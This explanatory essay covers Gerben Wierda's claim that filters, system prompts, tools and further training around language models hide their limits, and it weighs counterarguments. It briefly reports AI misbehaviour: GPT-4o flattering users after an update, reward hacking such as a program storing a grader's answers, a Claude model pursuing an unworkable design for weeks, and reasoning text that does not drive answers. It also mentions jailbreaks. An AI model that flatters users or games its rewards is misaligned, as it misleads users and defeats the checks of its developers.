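# Gerben Wierda on how AI companies engineer around the limits of language models

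## Who Gerben Wierda is, and what surrounds the model in a chatbot

Gerben Wierda, a Dutch IT and enterprise architect, argues that AI companies have made large language models useful for many tasks without making them generally intelligent. He thinks even the newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, only approximate reasoning through an extra layer.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to estimate which piece of text comes next. Few people use an LLM on its own. They use products such as ChatGPT, which surround the model with other software and whose makers train it further after the first round on text alone. Wierda calls such systems "wide AI", a category he adds to the familiar ones of narrow AI, which does one job, and artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means the ability to learn and handle new kinds of tasks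 as people do, but definitions differ, and some of the disagreement over Wierda's claim results from those differences.

Wierda has worked in large institutions as an enterprise architect, planning how an organisation's work, software and machines fit together. Iasa Global's *Gerben Wierda*, a profile on the site of an association of IT architects, lists posts as Lead Architect of the Dutch judiciary, head of forensic IT at the Dutch Forensic Institute, and architect at APG, which manages about 500 billion euros for some five million members of Dutch pension funds. He has written two books, *Mastering ArchiMate*, a manual for a language architects use to draw models of organisations, and *Chess and the Art of Enterprise Architecture*. According to the blurb in BooksRun's *Mastering ArchiMate Edition 3.1*, he has a physics degree from Groningen and has supervised one of the largest such models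 in the world. The chess book came out in 2015, and a year later Itana (2016), a group of university architects, ran a book club on it that attracted more than 30 members.

Wierda's writing on language models took shape in the autumn of 2023. On 10 October, at an enterprise architecture conference in London, he gave a 45-minute talk that IRM UK's *Final Agenda EABPM* (2023) lists as "What Every Architect Should Understand About Generative AI (ChatGPT And Friends)". Qwoted's *Enterprise Architecture Business Process Management Conference Europe 2023* names him on the event's advisory board. Wierda (2023) describes the aim as a "non-technical but correct" account that skips the inner design of the network and explains what the models do with language, how their errors arise and what to expect of them later. One listener asked why this story wasn't everywhere.

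Wierda then wrote posts on R&A, the site he runs alongside his day job, where he collects them under the title "ChatGPT and Friends". By December, *Worth Reading* (2023) on the ipSpace blog was recommending "another AI-buster article" of his, on what "state of the art" means in AI benchmarks. In *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind*, he argued that ChatGPT only shortens a text when asked to summarise it, and a blogger shared the post as a warning to newsrooms. He wrote the wide AI post after OpenAI's o3 model did very well at the end of 2024 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was confident that it could build AGI. Wierda replied that this confidence might rest on a confusion about what "learning" is. His post on reasoning models came later.

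Wierda's other subject in these years is complexity. He summarises his 2024 talks as arguing that IT gains reliable performance but loses agility, because large systems are brittle and become ever harder to change. He also describes human intelligence as mostly "mental automation", which is fast and energy-efficient but "quick and dirty".

### How the model produces an answer

The model at the centre of a chatbot repeatedly takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Durham University's *Generative AI* gives an example of nine words that become eleven tokens in GPT-4, because "programmatic" splits into "program" and "matic", and "tokenizing" into "token" and "izing". Each model has a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary, with roughly 100,000 entries for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-4o. Virtuelle Akademie's *LLMs* repeats the common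 rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens with related meanings have vectors that lie close together. Layer after layer of arithmetic then transforms these vectors. What the arithmetic does depends on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. At the end comes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The lecture slides *Introduction to Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Generative AI* write the result as a conditional probability:

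P(tokenₙ | tokenₙ₋₁, …, token₁)

This is the probability of each candidate for position *n*, given all the tokens before it. Those tokens, called the context, consist of the user's question, whatever the company has placed before it, and the answer so far. So the probabilities depend on the parameters and the context.

Picking a token is a separate step, and the company can adjust it. Lab42's *How do you humanise talking machines (but without the bad parts)?* describes the trade-off. Always taking the most probable continuation gives reliable but often boring text, and allowing more risk makes it livelier but less reliable. The usual control is a number called the temperature, *T*. The software divides each raw score by *T* before converting it to a probability, so that a token's probability is proportional to e^(score/*T*). If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, then at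 a temperature of 1 the first has a 73% chance and the second 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap, with chances of 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 narrows the gap, with chances of 62% and 38%. None of this is hidden in principle. In September 2023 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that some models could return, with each token, up to five alternatives and their scores.

The chosen token is then added to the context, and the calculation runs again until the model produces a token that marks the end. An answer of 300 words takes about 400 rounds. The parameters don't change during this process, so a chatbot can follow a conversation only because the product feeds the earlier turns back in as context. The context window, which *Introduction to Generative AI* explains is the amount of text a model can consider at one time, limits how much can be fed in, and a longer document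 won't fit whole.

No separate step in this cycle checks a sentence against the world. The same calculation produces true and false statements, so people who explain LLMs, including Wierda, treat errors as a product of the normal process rather than a breakdown in it.

The context can still accomplish a surprising amount. The slides *Ins and outs of LLMs* (2025) include a well-known demonstration with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The prompt defined an invented word, "farduddle", as jumping up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence that used it. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles". The definition in the context was enough for the model to use a new word with its parameters unchanged.

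### One question through a full product

Suppose a customer asks an energy company's chatbot, "My tariff changed on 1 November. What will I pay in a year if I use 2,750 kilowatt-hours?" A bare LLM would continue that text with something plausible. The company wants the right amount, written in its house style, so it adds software around the model.

A filter may check the question before it reaches the model. The filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that looks for text the company doesn't want, such as threats or attempts to make the chatbot ignore its instructions. It can block a message, but it lets this question through.

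Next the product places a system prompt ahead of the customer's words. This is ordinary text in which the company tells the model to answer only questions about energy contracts, use the calculator for amounts, and refer complaints to a member of staff. Customers don't normally see it. For the model, it is more context, made up of tokens that make some continuations more likely than others.

The model still lacks the new tariff, because training a large model takes months and its parameters don't reflect prices that changed after training ended. Retrieval augmentation can supply the tariff. Search software compares the question with the company's documents, often by turning both into vectors and taking the nearest matches, and copies the best passages into the context. If it finds the current price sheet, with 0.2874 euros per kilowatt-hour and a standing charge of 6.95 euros a month, the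 text that the model continues will contain both figures.

The remaining task is the sum. Chatbots built on LLMs could solve hard diagnostic puzzles in medicine but sometimes struggled with calculations that any calculator does easily, a weakness that Cerrato and Halamka (2024), in *Generative AI*, attribute to the basic way these chatbots work. A tool call passes the sum to a calculator. The model produces a short piece of text in an agreed format that names the calculator and gives it 2,750 × 0.2874 + 12 × 6.95. The outer software recognises the format, halts the generation, runs the calculation and puts the result, 873.75, into the context. The model then resumes generating and writes a sentence that includes the calculator's result.

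The tool also changes the kind of mistake to look for. Joining Dots' *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* uses counting as an example. Once a tool is available, a correct count depends on whether the system recognises that it has to count and calls the right tool. The remaining failures are rarer but harder to predict and diagnose. In the energy example, the calculator will multiply correctly, but if the search software had found last year's price sheet, the customer would get a wrong answer based on an outdated price.

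A second filter may check the finished reply before it appears. It can block the text or replace it with a standard refusal, without involving the model in that decision.

### Outer software and further training

The filters, the system prompt, the retrieval and the calculator are software around the model, and none of them changes its parameters. Removing them would leave the same model, with the strengths and weaknesses it had before.

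The model in the energy company's chatbot has been trained further since its first training run. That run produced the base model, which continues text of any kind and may well follow a question with more questions, as on an exam paper. *Ins and outs of LLMs* sums up the difference as "ChatGPT = GPT + Chat". To add the chat part, developers first collect example conversations written by people and train the model on them, adjusting its parameters to make such replies more probable. Durham University's *How does generative AI work* notes that some models are trained further on specialized material, such as English case law or a programming language.

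Human feedback training goes a step beyond imitation. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use many thousands of these judgments to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. They fit it so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance that people prefer it. Then the LLM produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the LLM's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. All of this happens long before the energy customer types a question. No rater looks at the reply,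 but the raters' preferences affect the probability of every token in it.

The two kinds of add-on therefore have different implications for claims about the limits of LLMs. Giving a model a calculator doesn't show whether the model itself can multiply. Further training changes the model, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given limit has changed.

They also differ in how a company undoes them. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it praise almost anything a user wrote. OpenAI first tried to fix this in the outer software, by changing the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. Willison obtained the old and new prompts and published a comparison. Rewording a few lines of context was quick, but it left the updated parameters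 in place. Within days OpenAI withdrew the update and restored an earlier version of the model.

In practice many features need both. The energy company's calculator is outer software, but a model only produces well-formed tool calls at the right moments because developers have trained it on examples of them. Reasoning models also depend on both training and context. Developers train them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards chains of steps that end in a correct answer. When such a model works on a question, its parameters stay fixed, like any other model's, and each step affects the output by becoming part of the context from which the model calculates the next token.

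## Wierda's case that add-ons hide the limits

On 7 February 2024 Wierda published a post titled *The Department of Engineering the Hell out of AI*. A commenter on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, linked to the post and summarized its argument. The commenter wrote that OpenAI and Google already know that LLMs have limits, "which is why they are engineering the hell *around* the models" instead of making them ever larger.

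Wierda's argument contains three claims, and it is easy to accept all of them after seeing evidence for one. The first is that a calculator or a filter leaves the model's own weakness in place, which researchers can check by switching the add-on off and testing again. The second is that users who see the product get a sum right conclude that the model can do arithmetic. Whether that is true depends on what people believe. The third is that a product improved in this way is no closer to AGI than before, and judging that depends on what one takes general intelligence to be.

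### Handing the sum to Python

By early 2024 ChatGPT could answer an arithmetic question by writing a short Python program, running it and putting the result in its reply. It did this because errors add up when a model writes out a long number by itself. If the model has a 95% chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, it has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of getting an eight-digit answer right and a 36% chance with twenty digits. The same error rate matters less in prose, because a paragraph with one odd word in twenty is still readable.

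Real models fail in a less uniform way. *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes an attempt to coach GPT-4 through longer multiplications by having it split the numbers into parts, multiply the parts and add up the results. This worked for three-digit numbers, and GPT-4 also got 2,357 × 15 right. With two four-digit numbers, it still split the problem correctly and worked out the sixteen intermediate products, but it couldn't add them up. The blogger thought that further training might fix this, and mentioned that it helps to put spaces between the digits or to write the ones digit first.

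Some failures appear in prose rather than in sums. *GPT-4 with Calc*, by GitHub Next, a research group at the software company GitHub, includes GPT-4's written comparison of two clothing retailers' results. GPT-4 put Gap ahead of lululemon in both absolute and relative growth, but in the same sentence gave Gap's growth as 2% and lululemon's as 28%. The group based its proposed remedy on the observation that LLMs calculate badly but are good at writing code that calculates.

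This is good evidence that the limit stays in the model, since GPT-4 without Python adds as badly as before. The retail example also suggests how the limit could stay hidden. Someone who has watched ChatGPT get a hundred sums right has little reason to check a sentence about which company grew faster, and the product may not call the tool for that kind of sentence. This is a plausible guess, but neither source tested what users believe.

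The arithmetic case is weaker evidence about AGI, because the model itself works out which calculation the question requires in order to write the right program.

Further training can also move the limit. In October 2024 Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, reported that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, struggled to multiply large numbers, especially beyond nine digits. Fourteen months earlier, the blogger at Columbia had seen GPT-4 fail at four digits. The tests were different, so the two figures aren't an exact measure of progress, but they make it hard to treat any particular number of digits as a permanent limit of LLMs. Wierda's point about arithmetic holds for software added around the model, but when applied to further training it has to be tied to a specific model and date.

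### Thirty-two answers to one question

Google announced Gemini in December 2023, and Wierda wrote a post about its benchmark results within days. The headline figure came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. According to Google, Gemini Ultra, the largest version, scored 90.0%, against 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4. Google noted in a footnote that evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques.

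The difference is larger than the footnote suggests. Google's technical report on Gemini calls the method behind the 90.0% uncertainty-routed chain of thought. For each exam question, Gemini wrote out 32 separate lines of reasoning, each ending in an answer. If enough of the answers agreed, the most common one counted. Otherwise, the software discarded them and used the answer Gemini gave without writing out any reasoning. The researchers chose the threshold for agreement by testing it on a separate set of questions. *Worth Reading* is therefore mistaken when it hints that the model gets 32 step-by-step examples before the question, because the 32 texts were Gemini's own attempts at the question.

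Voting can help even when the model knows nothing new. Take a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, and let the majority of five independent tries decide. The majority is right if three, four or five of the tries are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

That is a gain of eight percentage points, and with 31 tries accuracy rises to about 87%. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the model already has, so if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five tries is right only 32% of the time.

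The gain also depends on the tries being independent, and with Gemini they evidently weren't. In the technical report, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% answering directly and 85.0% with a plain vote among 32 lines of reasoning. A model that has a fact wrong will probably get it wrong again on the next try, and then the wrong answer wins the vote. Most of the improvement came from the fallback rule, which raised the score to 90.0%. The same method raised GPT-4's score from 84.2% to 87.3%.

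| How the model answered MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Direct answer, as in the voting experiment | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 lines of reasoning, vote, fallback rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 was ahead when both models answered once, and Gemini was ahead when both used the full method. Google compared Gemini's score from the bottom row with GPT-4's from the top row. Gemini's claimed lead over human experts also depends on the method. The lead was 0.2 points, and with direct answers Gemini would have been nearly six points behind.

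This example is the most direct support for the claim that add-ons hide the limits. A reader of the announcement would think the 90.0% measured what Gemini knows, but it measured Gemini plus a procedure that few customers would run. Google published the procedure in the technical report, but most people saw only the headline. The example also supports the claim about the model, because the same parameters produced both the 84.0% and the 90.0%.

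Another comment on Marcus's newsletter, this one linking to Wierda's post on Gemini, draws a bleaker conclusion from the benchmarks. The commenter estimates that GPT-4 has about a 1 in 100 billion chance of writing a correct program of 1,000 lines, and that Gemini improves this to 1 in 20 million. This is the eight-digit calculation again on a larger scale. If each line is right or wrong independently, those odds mean that 97.5% and 98.3% of lines are right. The estimate is weak because it assumes that nobody checks the program until it is finished. Programmers run their code, read the error messages and repair it, and coding products built on LLMs now do the same and routinely produce working programs much longer than 1,000 lines. The estimate was a reasonable warning about writing 1,000 lines in one go, but it badly underrated what a model can do when it can test and correct its code.

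### The pension paper

Wierda's first-hand evidence comes from May 2024, when he asked ChatGPT to summarise a 50-page paper on Dutch pensions, a subject he knew from his work. The summary read well but left out the main proposal, which took up about a quarter of the paper. After trying a second paper, he concluded in *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind* that the model was shortening the texts rather than summarising them. In the original version of the post, he called this difference "fundamental". Shortening a paper only requires using fewer words, while summarising it requires working out which part the rest supports, and that part may be brief.

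Wierda attributes the result to the two things that determine an LLM's output, the parameters and the context. If the training data contained a lot about a subject, the parameters pull the summary towards what people usually write about it, regardless of what the paper proposes. If the context dominates, the model condenses the text it was given, and the topics that fill the most pages get the most attention.

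The part about volume is half right. Attention is the step in the network's arithmetic that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current calculation. Each of those tokens gets a score *s* for how well it matches what the calculation is looking for, and its share of the total is

e^*s* / (sum of e^*s* over all the tokens)

Since the shares add up to 1, a large number of unremarkable tokens can leave an important one with only a small share. A token with a score of 5 gets 43% among 200 tokens with a score of 0, but only 7% among 2,000 of them. With a score of 8, it would get 60% even among the 2,000, so a good enough match can outweigh volume. How good the matches are depends on training, so the formula doesn't force a model to favour whatever is longest.

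Volume also doesn't explain this failure well. The proposal fills a quarter of the paper, so a model that condensed everything in proportion would have given it a quarter of the summary. The influence of the model's parameters would have to explain the omission, and two papers aren't enough to show that it does.

Later notes on the post describe a case in which Gemini summarised a web page poorly because the software around the model hadn't given it the live page. It did well once the text was pasted into the prompt. Add-ons can evidently hide a model's strengths as well as its weaknesses, and a user who sees only a poor summary can't tell whether the model or the surrounding software is at fault. Wierda also notes that live search can lower the quality of an answer.

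The evidence is a handful of cases on models from 2024. These products pick tokens partly at random, so a second try might have produced a better or worse summary. The test does show that a reader couldn't detect the omission from the summary alone. Wierda noticed it because he knew the paper, and people usually ask for summaries of things they haven't read. This matters more to the claim that users can't see the limits than how often the failure occurs.

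### Filters as "an admission of defeat"

The commenter who linked to the February 2024 post also wrote that OpenAI had GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, in 2019 and spent three years training it further with human feedback to be helpful, honest and harmless. After the 2022 launch, the commenter said, users found so many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) that within months the company "had to resort to filtering (an admission of defeat)".

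The dates don't quite fit. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT in November 2022 already mentioned a separate moderation system to warn about or block some unsafe content. OpenAI therefore expected its training to be imperfect and had a filter ready at launch, rather than adding one only after the training had failed in public.

A weaker version of the point holds. Companies filter a model's output because, even after further training, the model may still write, say, instructions for a weapon. Like training, system prompts make unwanted text less likely but not impossible. Whether this counts as defeat depends on what the training was for. Human feedback made GPT-3's successors far more likely to answer the question someone had asked, and that improvement remains even though the training failed to stop every jailbreak.

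The commenter also takes the add-ons as a sign that the companies had given up on making models bigger. Six days after the February post, Wierda wrote another asking whether Sam Altman's reported plan to raise 7 trillion dollars would rescue AI, and the newsletter's comments include a link to it with the remark that parameter volume "seems to scale even worse". But calculators cost next to nothing, so a company that expected larger models to learn arithmetic eventually would still connect one in the meantime. Add-ons show that the current model has a weakness, but they are poor evidence about the weaknesses of the next one.

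### Reasoning models and wide AI

Reasoning models are a harder case for Wierda because developers have changed the parameters, so he can't point to the same model underneath. He argues that these models are still only estimating. They "add a certain depth" but no reasoning, he writes, "just another 'level of indirection' when approximating". In programming, indirection means reaching something through an intermediate step. An ordinary LLM estimates what an answer to the question would look like, while a reasoning model first estimates what working out the answer would look like and then continues from that text.

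This describes the mechanism accurately, but it doesn't show that the chain isn't reasoning unless one already believes that no series of estimates could be reasoning. A student doing long division also writes digits in a practised order, and writing out the steps produces the right answer.

Wierda doesn't dismiss the results. He calls the extra level "sometimes powerful" and "always costly". A model that writes 5,000 tokens of intermediate steps before a 400-token answer has to run 5,400 times instead of 400. His 2023 talk also set out to show both "how impressive they are" and how the errors arise. A clever technique can still be a trick, and cheap output can disrupt people's work even if it isn't good. Wierda experienced this himself when someone used generative AI to turn one of his posts into a podcast, and he coined the word "AI-slopcast" for the result.

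His post on wide AI addresses the claim about general intelligence. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI, the benchmark on which o3 did so well, shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in December 2024 that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took roughly 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles.

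The o3 result shows how easily the "confusions around 'learning'" that Wierda complains of can arise. Learning can mean training, which changes the model's parameters. It can also mean what a model does within its context, as when GPT-3 picked up the word "farduddle" or o3 worked out the rule of a puzzle from a few examples. Researchers call working from a few examples in context "few-shot learning", and Wierda had already played on the term in the title of his post on Gemini, about models that "take a shot at learning". People also learn in a way that neither meaning covers. Someone who works out a new kind of puzzle on Monday is better at it on Tuesday, without being retrained or given notes from Monday.

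On this understanding of learning, a general intelligence would acquire new abilities by itself. A company can widen a product by training it on more kinds of problem and connecting more tools, but people have to see the need for each addition, so widening alone doesn't make the product general. This standard is coherent but demanding, and o3, with its fixed parameters, didn't meet it. Someone who counts working out an unfamiliar rule from three examples as learning will see the same ARC-AGI score as a step towards AGI.

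In a short article that first appeared on LinkedIn, Wierda proposed imagination as another ingredient of real intelligence. He suggests that self-driving cars may need it, because driving takes more than reacting to sensors. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Either these cars have something like the imagination he had in mind, or driving requires less true intelligence than it seemed to.

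## The case that add-ons are real progress

Wierda judges the model alone and treats the software and training around it as ways of hiding its limits. Many people who build or study these systems would judge the model and these additions together. They were arguing with LLM sceptics in general rather than with Wierda, but their arguments apply directly to his claims.

### The whole system

Most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. They use paper or a calculator, just as they look up facts in a library, and we don't call them incompetent for it. Recognising that a problem needs a calculator, and setting up the calculation correctly, is part of the skill. If that is true of people, a fair test of an AI product should let it use its tools.

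Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that by September 2025 reasoning models combined thinking, searching and acting, where acting mostly meant running code. Search helps because a model's parameters stay fixed while the world changes. It also changes the typical error from an invented fact to missing context. Lambert thinks the quality of such systems now depends far more on the software around the model than on finding the best parameters. He adds that better tools take "substantial engineering effort", while better models still require open-ended research. Wierda would recognise this description, but Lambert counts the engineering as progress.

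What researchers choose to test matters a great deal in a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 and 20 take 1,048,575. Researchers at Apple had reasoning models write out every move without tools, and the models failed on the taller stacks. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued about what this meant. One objected that nobody could write out a million moves, but then conceded that the models often made mistakes within the first hundred. Another replied that the models failed at eight disks even when the researchers gave them the method.

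A Python program for the task takes only a few lines. It moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the rest on top of it, treating each smaller stack the same way. A model that writes this program has a solution for any number of disks, although it may be reproducing one from a textbook. A model that loses track at move 90 is bad at long, careful execution, which matters much less if it can run code.

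Wierda can accept most of this, since he already calls these systems "wide AI", meaning that they cover many tasks. But he denies that they are generally intelligent. His best reply would probably be that people still do the judging. A person with a calculator notices when a result can't be right, and looks for another tool when the calculator doesn't help. For the energy company's chatbot, engineers decided that customers would need a calculator and a price sheet. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whom Willison quoted in February 2025, compares LLMs with writing, libraries and Wikipedia, "cultural technologies" that give people access to what others have created. On that view, an LLM with a calculator is like a better-equipped library, but it still has no judgment of its own. This reply is weaker when a model decides for itself that a question calls for a program, which developers now train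 models to do.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Suppose developers want a model to get better at programming. They give it a task, such as counting the days between two dates, and let it make 16 attempts, picking tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. An automatic grader then runs each program on dates for which it has the right answers. A program that passes earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0. Finally, an algorithm changes the model's parameters. In a common version, the change is proportional to

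sum over all attempts of (*r* − average *r*) × ∇ log P(attempt)

Here *r* is an attempt's reward, and the last term is the direction to move the parameters to make that attempt more probable. If 4 of the 16 programs pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to write programs like the four that worked. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The developers repeat this over many tasks.

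The same loop can teach a model to use tools. An attempt may include a web search or a trial run of the code. If attempts that search at the right moment succeed more often, training makes the model more likely to search at such moments, so nobody has to write a rule for when to search. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had rewarded its R1 model only for correct final answers, yet the model had learned to write long chains of reasoning. The group's Ege Erdil estimated that this stage cost about $1 million, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on a model's first training run.

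A patch, in the ordinary sense, repairs a fault that someone has already found. Giving a model a calculator or adding a line to its system prompt fits that description. Reinforcement learning fits it poorly, because the developers specify what counts as success and the model learns how to achieve it.

Wierda could reply, though this is again a reconstruction, that companies still patch, but with training tasks instead of tools. Mind Matters (2025), a site on natural and artificial intelligence, said that further training applies "bandages without curing the disease", because nobody can anticipate every question a user might ask. That criticism fits the correction of known bad answers better than it fits the loop above, which can improve a model's answers to questions nobody anticipated. It is harder to say how far that improvement extends. Jay Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs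 after navier-stokes*, grants that the leading companies can teach a model almost any specific task with a clear measure of success. But he thinks the models generalise well only to tasks close to those they trained on, and that even small changes can lead to failure or to reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the job, as a date-counting program would if it stored the answers to the grader's tests. Preventing it takes an exact specification, which can take more effort than the work itself. Kruer's example is processor design, where a typical project has about three specification and testing engineers for every designer.

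A case from November supports Kruer. In *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, Goedecke (2026) retells how a programmer asked a Claude model for a tool that would flag contradictions between stored memories. The tool could have used another LLM to compare the memories directly, but Claude spent weeks building a system that translated sentences into formal logic. When the programmer finally asked why the system didn't work, Claude immediately explained that the problem had been unsolved for 130 years. Goedecke suspects, but says he doesn't know for a fact, that the model chose badly because training environments gave models no way to call other LLMs, so they never practised it.

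Epoch AI, which is optimistic about reinforcement learning, also expects trouble where work is slow to check. A computer can check a proof in moments, but a person has to take the time to judge whether a video editor made a good cut, and Epoch AI thinks most economically valuable tasks are more like video editing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that companies could either keep adding training environments or find an approach that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else. Wierda's charge of patching would apply only to the first option. Lambert says that early critics who predicted reasoning models "won't generalize" were plainly wrong, but he cites no experiment that measures how well the models generalize.

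### Limits that models have crossed

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), Nicholas Carlini argues that nobody should be confident about where LLMs will stop improving. Carlini, a computer security researcher, disclosed in the essay that he was about to join Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He said he wouldn't be surprised if models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if after five years they had only become cheaper and somewhat better.

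Carlini compares improving LLMs to trying to reach the moon. Physical laws explain why taller towers and better balloons will never get there, but he sees no such law for LLMs, only a series of limits that people were sure the models couldn't pass. Around 2021, he was himself fairly certain that training on next-token prediction couldn't produce a model that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs or had any internal model of the world. Others thought a model couldn't exceed the quality of its training data, but models trained on the chess games of weak players played better than those players. Weak players make different mistakes, so a model that favours the most common move can avoid many of them.

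Carlini therefore asks sceptics to write down in advance the least impressive feat that would change their minds. He also offered to write a paper with anyone who could name a set of simple tasks that future models would fail, and gave the models a 70% chance of solving the tasks within a year or two.

Carlini concedes a lot to the other side. Anyone who claims that a machine can do everything people do has to show it, and getting past a few limits doesn't rule out a larger one later. GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's newest model, was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. The cost of the largest training runs had risen about a thousandfold in five years, and progress that depends on such spending can end when the money runs out. NASA's funding grew roughly fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, but its share of government spending then halved, and half a century later nobody had returned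 to the moon. Carlini believes that something fundamental will eventually limit LLMs, though he has "no earthly idea what that limitation will be".

Wierda could answer (this too is a reconstruction) that Carlini's list concerns what LLM products can do, while his own claim is about what kind of system they are. Engineering may get wide AI past one limit after another without making it general. He could add that optimists have also predicted badly. Carlini himself quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in the 1970s expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and Mind Matters cites Altman's prediction in November 2024 that AGI would arrive in 2025.

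This defence would leave no way to show that Wierda was wrong if no performance counted as general intelligence, so he needs his own criterion for it. His complaint about confusions over "learning" suggests that the criterion could be lasting learning without retraining, which researchers could at least test.

In 2026, the sociologist of science Harry Collins proposed a different limit in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He was writing after OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, a claim that many mathematicians criticised. Collins accepts that computers can discover things in a "closed space" of fixed rules or clean data, including things people never could. He argues that real scientific discovery also requires belonging to a community that invents language for problems nobody foresaw. Carlini had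 already described new knowledge as perhaps the last barrier he could think of, but one that is hard to define because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems, and Collins would similarly have to define which new words count.

### "It only predicts the next token"

Many sceptics think no list of achievements matters, because an LLM only ever predicts the next token. As a description of the output, this is correct. It also excludes very little, because the probability of any text can be written as a product of next-token probabilities:

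P(token₁, …, tokenₙ) = P(token₁) × P(token₂ | token₁) × … × P(tokenₙ | tokenₙ₋₁, …, token₁)

The equation holds for text from any source, including text written by a person. It gives the form of the output but does not specify what kind of process produces the probabilities.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with what it does. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing algebra isn't thinking about either. Alexander draws a closer parallel with predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. People who learned arithmetic partly by predicting a teacher's next word still carry the one when they add. Similarly, training a network to predict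 the next token can give it methods that look nothing like a table of which words tend to follow which.

His example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts line breaks. If lines are 80 characters wide and the current line has reached character 76, a six-letter word won't fit, so the line has to end. Claude must therefore keep track of the character count, although its input consists of tokens rather than letters. The researchers found that it represents the count as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line width by, in effect, rotating one curve against another. Predicting a line break is literally next-token prediction, and the network does it by measuring and comparing lengths.

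AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* goes further. A crude model can predict that "fever" follows "cough" in a case history because the words often occur together, but as predictions improve, further gains eventually require something like a theory of the disease. The essay concludes that there is no clear ceiling. It describes well what training rewards, but a real model may learn much less than the theory. Alexander's argument is safer because it claims less. As one of his readers pointed out, he doesn't say that LLMs are as intelligent as people, only that the phrase can't settle whether they are.

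A language model performs a fixed amount of computation per token, which limits what it can do in a single step. Writing out intermediate steps loosens this limit. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites a mathematical result that models of this type can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write such steps than when they answer at once. This result counts against the word "just" in Wierda's remark that reasoning models add "just another 'level of indirection'", because the extra level allows computations that a single step can't perform.

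Wierda replies that the result is still approximation. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) supports Wierda's account of the mechanism, explaining that reasoning traces "really are just text" that the model has learned to write into a scratchpad. There is also evidence that the answers don't always depend on what this text says. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, models trained on nonsense steps can still get right answers.

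These findings are a problem for the view that the written steps record the model's thinking. They are also a problem for Wierda's account, because if half of the text hardly matters, some of the work must be happening elsewhere in the network. Reinforcement learning may explain the padding, because when the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces every token in a successful attempt equally, whether or not it was useful.

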